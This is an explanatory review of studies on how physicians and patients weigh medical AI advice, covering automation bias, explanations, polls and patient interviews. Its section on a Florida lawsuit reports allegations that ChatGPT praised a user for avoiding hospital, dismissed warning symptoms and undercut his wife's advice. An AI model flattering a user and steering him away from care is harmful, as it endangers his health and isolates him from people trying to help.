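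Medical training did not prevent the error, but the results don't show that AI caused it, because every physician saw labels from an AI system. In an earlier study by the same team, laypeople made similar mistakes with labels that were not presented as coming from AI. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable were also no more likely to follow its labels when giving the drug. A label from a colleague or a hospital protocol might therefore have had the same effect.

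Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI could have been sensible because the disease was unfamiliar. The physicians had no relevant knowledge to check the labels against, and they may have assumed that someone had already validated the system. These reasons could excuse treating the first few patients according to their labels, but they are a weaker excuse for rating the useless drug at 67.6 after watching 60 patients.

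### Treatment plans the AI did not name

In the sepsis experiment in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), doctors could use their own knowledge. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI system found the 100 most similar cases in its data and recommended the treatment that had been followed by the fewest deaths.

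The researchers first compared the system's recommendations with what doctors had done for 6,928 past patients. The recommendations were associated with better outcomes overall, but not in some kinds of complex case, where doctors would most want help. They then gave 228 US critical care physicians between four and six complex cases based on real patients. A panel of five specialists had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's advice.

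| What physicians saw | Chose one of the best treatments | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made decisions significantly better or worse than no advice. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it, and significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, less direct advice did not protect physicians' own reasoning.

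Physicians chose the AI's recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they had no advice. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations, so there was little sign that physicians could tell which recommendations to accept in full.

The AI also affected how often physicians chose plans it had not recommended. Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and counted how often physicians chose a plan next to the recommended one. When the recommendation was good, these neighbouring choices fell from 48.7% without advice to 21.3% with it. When it was poor, they rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, although that rise alone could be due to chance. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant. When physicians received poor advice, the neighbouring plans they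 chose were among the best treatments far more often than the more distant plans they chose.

Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians adapted weak advice into better plans. But physicians could produce much of this pattern without judging the advice, if each of them moved one step towards whatever the AI recommended. When the advice was good, many would start on a plan next to the recommended one and end up on the recommended one. When the advice was poor, more of them would start further away and end up on a plan next to the recommended one. The study also had only six cases, so the best treatments may have been next to the AI's poor recommendations by chance.

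Either way, a study that recorded only whether doctors accepted the AI's advice would have missed part of its influence. If a doctor truthfully told Anna that they hadn't followed the AI's recommendation, it could still have affected their decision.

### Laypeople and physicians given explanations

Many medical AI systems explain their predictions, which should help users decide when to trust them. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians.

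The laypeople looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI system was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. The table shows how AI advice changed laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points.

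| What the AI system showed | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations changed laypeople's accuracy the most, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Compared with a bare prediction, they raised it by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. On these figures, written explanations improve average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so laypeople gained overall. The overall differences between the formats were not statistically significant.

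The physicians had the harder task of naming the three most likely diagnoses for each photograph from dozens of skin conditions. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and this rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a layperson uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

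The experiment is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. Physicians who are right only 11.5% of the time can't become much less accurate. A physician who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and entered a different wrong one would get the same score as a physician who copied the AI. The diagnoses physicians had in mind were also usually wrong.

Xu and colleagues tried to account for the difference in difficulty by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the AI was right, and the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But someone who ignores the AI and doesn't know the answer also counts as deferential, so the students may just have known less dermatology.

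AI predictions with written explanations raised physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, and predictions alone raised it by about 26 points. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with no explanation, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Explanations did seem to help physicians judge their own answers, since the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was .49 with written explanations and .08 without AI. For laypeople, a written explanation of a wrong prediction weakened that correlation.

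The share of physicians classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's prediction and a written explanation before making their own diagnosis than when they made a diagnosis first. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. Patients in the German experiments preferred that doctors reach their own view first.

### Why an explanation can add weight without exposing errors

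An explanation helps someone detect errors only if wrong answers come with worse explanations and that person can tell the difference. Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time, and a layperson finds 95% of its explanations for right answers convincing and 90% of those for wrong answers. A convincing explanation then raises the odds that an answer is right from 4:1 to only about 4.2:1. If it makes the layperson much more willing to follow the advice, they are giving the explanation too much weight.

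Suppose an expert also finds 95% of the explanations for right answers convincing, but finds a fault in half of those for wrong answers. A convincing explanation raises the odds that the answer is right to 7.6 to 1. If the expert finds a fault, the odds fall to 2 to 5, and the expert should probably reject the advice. When a layperson finds a fault, the odds are still 2 to 1 in favour of the answer, so the explanation is almost useless to them as a test of the advice.

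In one case in the skin experiment, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the written explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. To see that this did not settle the diagnosis, a reader had to know that asymmetry, a real warning sign of melanoma, also occurs in some benign moles. A layperson could see the asymmetry in the photograph and feel that they had checked the diagnosis. GPT-4V wrote the explanations to fit predictions that another model had already made, so it gave supporting reasons for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

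Lack and colleagues, who argue against asking AI models for reasons, find the same problem among clinicians. They cite research showing that almost every type of explanation affects how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. In a study of paediatric care they describe, some explanations contradicted known medical facts, and some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't". These participants knew enough to spot the fault but treated it as a sign of the AI's superior understanding.

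Lack and colleagues add that people may still accept a model's wrong answer even when they have an accurate account of how the model reached it. They favour basing trust on good studies of whether a tool improves patients' outcomes, an idea they take from the philosopher Alex John London. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show which patients benefit. Doctors could likewise rely on an AI tool if studies show that it improves outcomes, and could learn from those studies in which kinds of case it tends to fail.

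Some evidence, however, suggests that explanations make AI advice more useful. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that explaining a diagnosis helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

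Their figures on wrong diagnoses don't clearly show that the reasoning helped radiologists detect errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the standard output did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. Part of the reasoning's advantage may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it was not statistically significant when they compared only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

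A third group of radiologists saw a list of five possible diagnoses, which resembles how doctors normally reason. When the first diagnosis was wrong, they gave it as their answer 63–80% of the time. As in the sepsis experiment, offering alternatives did not make doctors less dependent on the AI.

Explanations also raised the average accuracy of the 76 dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), from 79.9% with plain AI predictions to 82.7%. With explanations, 34 of them did better and 20 did worse. The average gain could have come from dermatologists catching more of the AI's errors or just following its correct advice more often.

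### Experience and training in AI

If expertise protects doctors from wrong advice, the most experienced ones should resist it best. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

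Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly in the same two cases. Experience helped considerably when the AI was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists then rated most mammograms incorrectly. The gap between each group's two figures reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy.

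Very experienced radiologists were wrong 54.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, compared with 17.7% when it was right. Two radiologists who use the same tool are therefore likely to make some of the same mistakes, even if they never speak to each other. Anna would get a more independent second opinion from a radiologist who reads her scan without that tool.

Experience can also reduce what doctors gain from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Much of the benefit disappeared when the models' answers were biased, and the physicians with the most to gain from the lists also had the least knowledge to help them recognize bad ones.

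Doctors can also learn about AI itself. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians assessed six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The researchers had put serious errors into the ChatGPT answers available to half of the physicians. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed answers scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

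So the training didn't fully protect these physicians. It may still have reduced the damage, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

### Right advice that doctors dismiss

Doctors can also harm patients by ignoring an AI system that is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 US physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through written patient cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

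The physicians with GPT-4 evidently left much of its ability unused. They may have rejected its correct answers or, like laypeople in the Oxford trial, asked it less useful questions than the researchers did. Strictly speaking, only rejecting correct answers would be underreliance.

The skin experiment provides clearer evidence of underreliance, although its researchers emphasise how well the physicians resisted the AI's errors. The AI was right in about 80% of cases, but the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 33%, even with the AI's help. They therefore put the AI's diagnosis first in at most about two in five of the cases where it was right. Their accuracy was about 60% when a right answer anywhere among their three diagnoses counted, so they often seem to have listed the AI's diagnosis without preferring it.

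Someone who thinks doctors should defer to a better AI system would see this as a failure. The physicians had a partial excuse, because they were judging an unfamiliar tool from a single photograph, without the patient's history. But their resistance to wrong advice looks less impressive if they also resisted correct advice.

More recent trials suggest that doctors can learn to use AI better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and studies that suggest larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or when the software is designed for doctors and AI to diagnose together. Together with the Pakistani trial, this suggests that training can help doctors benefit from correct advice but still leave them vulnerable to wrong advice.

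### Other professions

Experts outside medicine also accept machines' mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that researchers first described this automation bias in aviation and only later documented it in medicine.

Programmers may face a similar problem. Lack and colleagues observe that developers increasingly accept code from AI agents after only a light review. They cite research showing that AI assistants can produce insecure code and make programmers more confident that it is secure. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, which is more feedback than most doctors get, but a security flaw may not show up until someone attacks the program, much as a misdiagnosis can go undiscovered for years.

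The evidence from finance is less direct, because the participants in the experiment on personal finance decisions were not finance professionals and had no client's money at stake. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less of a system's advice than others did, even though all of it was right. If professionals behave the same way, confidence in their own skill could lead them to reject good advice without making them better at spotting bad advice.

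### Cases without patients or lawsuits

In the medical experiments above, doctors' mistakes could not hurt anyone or lead to a lawsuit. Real consequences might make doctors more careful. In practice, they could also examine the patient again, call a colleague or order another test, which a participant looking at a single photograph could not do. One physician in the sepsis study spent longer on the cases because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision", and the threat of a lawsuit could have a similar effect.

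Liability could also push doctors towards the AI's advice, especially when it warns of disease. In the juror experiments, people judged a radiologist more harshly for missing a brain bleed if an AI system had found it. If a radiologist thinks a scan flagged by the AI has a 5% chance of showing a bleed, the best answer in an experiment that scores accuracy is that the scan is healthy. But in a hospital, ordering another scan may be better for the patient and is almost certainly safer for the radiologist. Experiments may therefore understate how often doctors act on AI warnings. An all-clear from the AI might have the opposite effect, because jurors were no harsher on radiologists when the AI had missed the bleed too.

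Courts generally ask whether a doctor acted as a reasonable physician would. Lack and colleagues worry that a model's explanation can look like the clinical reasoning this standard requires, while drawing attention away from evidence about the particular patient. Doctors can copy the AI's reasons into the patient's notes if they accept its advice, but have to write their own if they reject it. Vinas and colleagues similarly note that most physicians learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason to depart from them.

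Experiments also contain more AI errors than a good tool would make. The AI was wrong in 2 of 12 cases for laypeople in the skin study and in 12 of 50 in the mammogram study. A radiologist whose tool is wrong once in 100 scans would see few errors and might stop looking for them. The radiologist might then follow a larger share of the tool's wrong advice than the participants did, but would also receive much less of it.

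## How patients use AI advice in real care

In most of the experiments above, people judged advice about invented patients or imagined being ill. Polls and interviews can cover what people do about their own symptoms, but researchers then rarely know whether the AI's advice was right.

### How many people ask AI about their health

KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. In the past year, 32% had sought health information or advice from an AI tool or chatbot, compared with 80% from a health professional and 68% from a search engine. The 32% figure probably understates how many people read AI advice, because many search engines now show AI-generated summaries with their results.

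Of all adults, 27% had used AI to look up symptoms or conditions, 19% to explain test results or a diagnosis, 19% to compare treatments, and 16% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

Another KFF (2026) poll, of 2,480 adults, found that 29% used AI for health information at least once a month in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024. People also seem more confident in judging what chatbots tell them. In 2024, 56% told KFF they were not confident that they could tell true from false information from chatbots, while in May 2026, 56% were confident that they could do so for health information. The wording of the two questions may have differed, but nothing in the experiments with inaccurate answers suggests that people have also become better at telling true from false.

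Some people turn to AI because they can't easily see a doctor. If they ignored its advice, they might get none at all. Among people who had used AI for health, 19% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% cited the lack of a regular provider or an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% cited the lack of a provider or appointment. Thinking that AI information was as reliable as a provider's was a major reason for 18% of all users.

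Of the people who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% later saw a doctor or other provider. The other 42%, about 12% of all adults, did not all use AI in place of a doctor. Some had minor complaints that needed no care, some only wanted general information, and some may have ignored a chatbot's advice to get help. KFF did not report what the AI had advised, so the poll doesn't show how many people stayed home because a chatbot reassured them.

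### When AI and the doctor agree

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) studied how patients use AI advice when they see a doctor. Between August 2025 and January 2026, they interviewed 48 adults in China who had used AI to interpret symptoms or get health advice. They then surveyed 546 people who had both used AI in this way and seen a health professional in the previous six months.

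The interviewees mostly consulted AI when a symptom worried them but did not seem serious enough for a hospital, or when it started at night. Others wanted to avoid long waits, time off work or an embarrassing conversation. Several anxious people found AI less alarming than an internet search, which tended to lead them to the worst possibilities. Some who usually put off seeing a doctor took their symptoms more seriously after consulting AI. One said its warning not to delay had stopped them thinking the problem would go away on its own.

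Most interviewees reported that AI strengthened their trust in doctors or left it unchanged. One person with stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news. The AI and the doctor both gave recent meals as the more likely cause, which made the person trust the doctor more. Others used AI after an appointment to understand a brief or technical explanation. This made some of them less suspicious that the doctor was prescribing unnecessary treatment.

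Ding and Wang's survey, which used five-point scales, fits these accounts. Among people who thought equally well of AI's explanations, trust in physicians was 0.15 points higher for each additional point they scored on agreement between AI and their doctors, and 0.20 points higher for each additional point on how much AI had helped them understand their doctors.

These links don't show that agreement caused the trust. Someone who already trusts doctors may remember the times when AI agreed with them, and someone who rates generously will rate everything highly. Ding and Wang measured everything at the same time and did not adjust for age, education or health. The experiments also give some reason for doubt, because in the lung study an AI system that agreed with the radiologist did not raise the radiologist's ratings. But those participants read about an unfamiliar AI system, whereas the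 Chinese patients had chosen their chatbot and described their own symptoms to it.

### When they differ

Interviewees said that small differences between the AI's advice and their doctor's were more common than serious ones. The small differences were about matters such as the choice of medicine, cost or how to manage symptoms at home. People typically responded by asking the doctor questions or seeing another doctor, and they rarely sided with the AI.

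One interviewee had a sudden flare-up of gum disease late at night and learned from AI that irrigation (rinsing out the area) might help. The next day a dentist recommended pulling the tooth. The patient told the dentist they were afraid of this, which the dentist may not have known, and asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed. AI made the patient aware of an option they could ask about without overruling the dentist. We can't tell from the interview whether pulling the tooth would have been better, since the dentist agreed only that irrigation could relieve the pain.

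The most serious disagreement involved shingles, a viral infection that usually causes a painful rash. An AI system suggested that a patient's radiating pain could be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and also recommended a breast examination. A second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and nobody found anything wrong with the breast. The patient then trusted the first doctor less.

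This reaction is understandable but may be unfair. Suppose 5 in every 100 patients with this kind of pain and no rash have a breast problem. A doctor who examines all 100 will find no breast problem in 95, and any of those 95 might conclude that the AI was right and the doctor wrong. But the examinations were worth doing to find the other five. The patient had learned that shingles was possible, which the first doctor may never have denied.

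The patient also took the dispute to a second doctor rather than back to the AI. Ding and Wang read this as a sign that people still treat doctors as the final authority, even when they lose trust in a particular one. But this is only one case, and their survey did not ask about specific disagreements.

### Why patients hide their use of AI

Many interviewees did not tell their doctors they had consulted AI. They presented its suggestions as their own thoughts or as tentative questions. One feared the doctor would take it as a lack of trust and "treat me differently". Those who did mention AI generally said the doctor responded well and explained more.

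Ding and Wang suggest that patients expect more resistance than doctors would offer. But patients may mention AI mainly to doctors who seem approachable, so the patients who kept quiet may have judged their own doctors correctly.

Hiding AI use also makes a doctor's agreement less informative than it seems. Ding and Wang observe that patients often treated agreement as independent confirmation. But a patient who has read in an AI's answer that her pain could be shingles may describe the symptoms that fit, or ask the doctor about shingles. If this sways the doctor, their agreement is weaker evidence, as when a second doctor partly repeats the first. A doctor who knew that the suggestion came from an AI could allow for this.

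Doctors have a similar reason not to mention that they used AI, because patients who find out trust them less. Anna and her surgeon could therefore both consult the same chatbot without telling each other, and Anna might mistake their agreement for two independent opinions.

### How much patients trust AI compared with doctors

In the Chinese survey, people rated their trust in physicians as a source of health information at 3.82 out of 5 and their trust in AI chatbots at 3.66, a gap of only about 0.15 standard deviations. Chatbots scored about the same as family and friends (3.63) and well above search engines (3.26).

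But everyone in the survey had used AI for health. In KFF's February and March poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. The gap between doctors and chatbots would almost certainly be wider in a sample that included people who avoid AI.

In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. The patients generally favoured AI in health care but preferred doctors to lead the decisions. The hospitals did not choose patients at random, so the results may not represent patients in those countries.

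### Men deciding whether to treat prostate cancer

Some men with prostate cancer face a choice much like Anna's. Under active surveillance, doctors monitor the cancer with regular tests and treat it only if it seems to be getting worse, so the patient may have to choose repeatedly between waiting and treatment. In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness to*, Chai, Abraham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 110 men on active surveillance in late 2025. Their median trust rating was 8 out of 10 for urologists and 6 for AI in healthcare.

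The men imagined that a doctor had confirmed they could have either treatment or continued surveillance, and that an AI system then recommended one of the two. Only five men refused to consider a recommendation for treatment, and four refused to consider one for surveillance. Most would have considered the AI's recommendation and then consulted a clinician or done their own research. Three would have accepted a recommendation for surveillance without checking it, but none would have done so for treatment.

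Chai and colleagues conclude that patients may start using AI in their care before they fully trust it. The men's answers support a weaker claim, because a patient can consider an AI's advice without it affecting his decision. For example, he might read the recommendation, ask his urologist and do whatever the urologist says. The men were also on surveillance already, so the three who would have accepted that recommendation outright might just have been happy to continue as before.

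The men trusted AI more for narrow tasks. Their median trust rating was 7 for AI systems trained to read prostate scans and 8 for radiologists, and at least half of the men trusted the AI at least as much as the radiologist. Chai and colleagues suggest that patients may see less difference between an AI system and a doctor they never meet. If so, part of the trust in urologists comes from the relationship rather than from beliefs about accuracy.

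Accuracy still mattered to them. More than half (55.5%) said they would trust AI more if studies showed it was more accurate than doctors, but only 31.8% said so if it was equally accurate. An AI system that was only as accurate as the urologist might therefore do little to increase their trust.

The men read patient newsletters and online groups about active surveillance, and Chai and colleagues estimate that only about 5.5% of those they contacted responded. People who join such groups probably do more of their own research than most patients. A third of the men had never used AI for health, so some were predicting how they would respond to something they had not tried.

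### The Florida lawsuit

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old Florida man and former pastor, sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out his side of the case. Doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms for about two years before he was diagnosed with a bowel disorder and chronic prostatitis in 2024. He started asking ChatGPT about his health that year. At first it recommended seeing a healthcare provider, but he alleges that these reminders faded as he used it more.

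In June 2025 Winters had several dizzy spells, one of which forced him to stop mid-sermon. An emergency crew examined him and said his condition appeared stable. He alleges that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, attributed the spells to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in a recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it allegedly called him "incredibly brave".

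On 13 July he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs, and nearly died. Hours earlier he had asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin. According to the complaint, the answer was that this was "not something dangerous", but the tenderness was an early sign of the embolism.

No court has made findings on these allegations. The complaint reproduces ChatGPT's messages and quotes hospital notes, including one in which a doctor rejected the diagnosis of dysautonomia, but Winters's lawyers chose what to include. In CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care. He also called it misguided to blame chatbots alone when someone's care goes wrong. Winters wants the court to block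 OpenAI's health service until someone has evaluated its safety. OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT the day after he sued, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block* (2026).

Even if every message is genuine, it may be hard to prove that the advice caused the embolism. According to the complaint, the patient's doctors blamed a lack of movement but also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If he already had clots when he first felt dizzy, they formed before any advice to stay in the recliner. The more serious charge would then be that ChatGPT's answers kept him from a diagnosis that could have prevented the larger embolism. He was so dizzy that he might have stayed in the chair anyway, and the emergency crew's assessment may also have reassured him.

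If the account is accurate, people around Winters were urging him to see a doctor, and his wife is a registered nurse. But he reported their views to ChatGPT, and its replies allegedly gave him reasons to discount them. After the embolism, he wrote that his wife would make him attend the rehabilitation his doctors recommended, and ChatGPT allegedly replied that her opinion "may not be safe for your unique situation". The Chinese patients usually took disagreements to a doctor, whereas Winters seems to have asked ChatGPT to settle a dispute in which it was one side. Lackey's objection to preemption fits this case well, since it is hard to reassess an authority while relying on it to judge its critics.

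One case can show, at most, that this kind of harm is possible, not how common it is or whether newer models would give the same advice. Lawsuits also leave out people whom AI has helped, since nobody would sue because a chatbot had sent them to hospital in time. Suppose that out of a million people who ask a chatbot about symptoms, its answers keep 20 away from urgent care and send 200 who would otherwise have waited. Someone like Winters might sue, just as they might if the two numbers were reversed.

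### People who follow AI advice and never see a doctor

The Chinese survey has the opposite bias because it sampled people who had seen a doctor. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about symptoms, and 420 of them don't see a doctor afterwards, as in KFF's poll. Such a survey would look much the same whether 4 or 200 of those 420 needed treatment and stayed at home because the chatbot reassured them. Ding and Wang's survey might have included a few such people, because they could have seen a doctor about something else, but none of its questions would have identified them. Ding and Wang's interviews did not require a visit to a doctor, but 48 volunteers, two thirds of them aged 18 to 25, are too few to estimate how often this happens. Both the survey and the interviews would miss people who died or became too ill to answer.

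The cheapest improvement would be adding questions to polls like KFF's. Pollsters could ask what the AI advised, what the person had planned to do before asking, and what they did next. This would give a rough count of people who changed their minds about seeing a doctor, but it would rely on respondents' memory and wouldn't show whether the advice was right.

Hospitals could ask patients with a serious condition, such as a pulmonary embolism, whether they had consulted a chatbot before coming in. If patients who came late had received reassuring answers much more often than patients who came promptly, this would suggest that the answers caused some of the delays. Many patients could show researchers the conversation on their phones instead of recalling it from memory. This method would miss people who died at home unless researchers also examined records of unexpected deaths.

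AI companies could help researchers start with the conversation instead. Users who described symptoms could record their plans before seeing an answer, and agree to let researchers link the conversation to their medical records. Doctors who didn't know the outcome could judge how urgently each person had needed care. Researchers could count the people who needed a doctor and had planned to see one, but stayed at home after a reassuring answer. They could also count those who had planned to stay at home but sought care because of a warning. But people who agree to share their records may be more careful about their health than others.

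A randomised trial would show most clearly how chatbot use affects patients. Researchers could offer a health chatbot to half of a large group, ask the other half to use whatever they normally would, and follow both halves through medical and death records. The Oxford trial compared groups this way, but only on invented scenarios. A trial with real patients would need to be much larger, because dangerous delays are probably rare. If they affected 1 person in 1,000 without the chatbot and 2 in 1,000 with it, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
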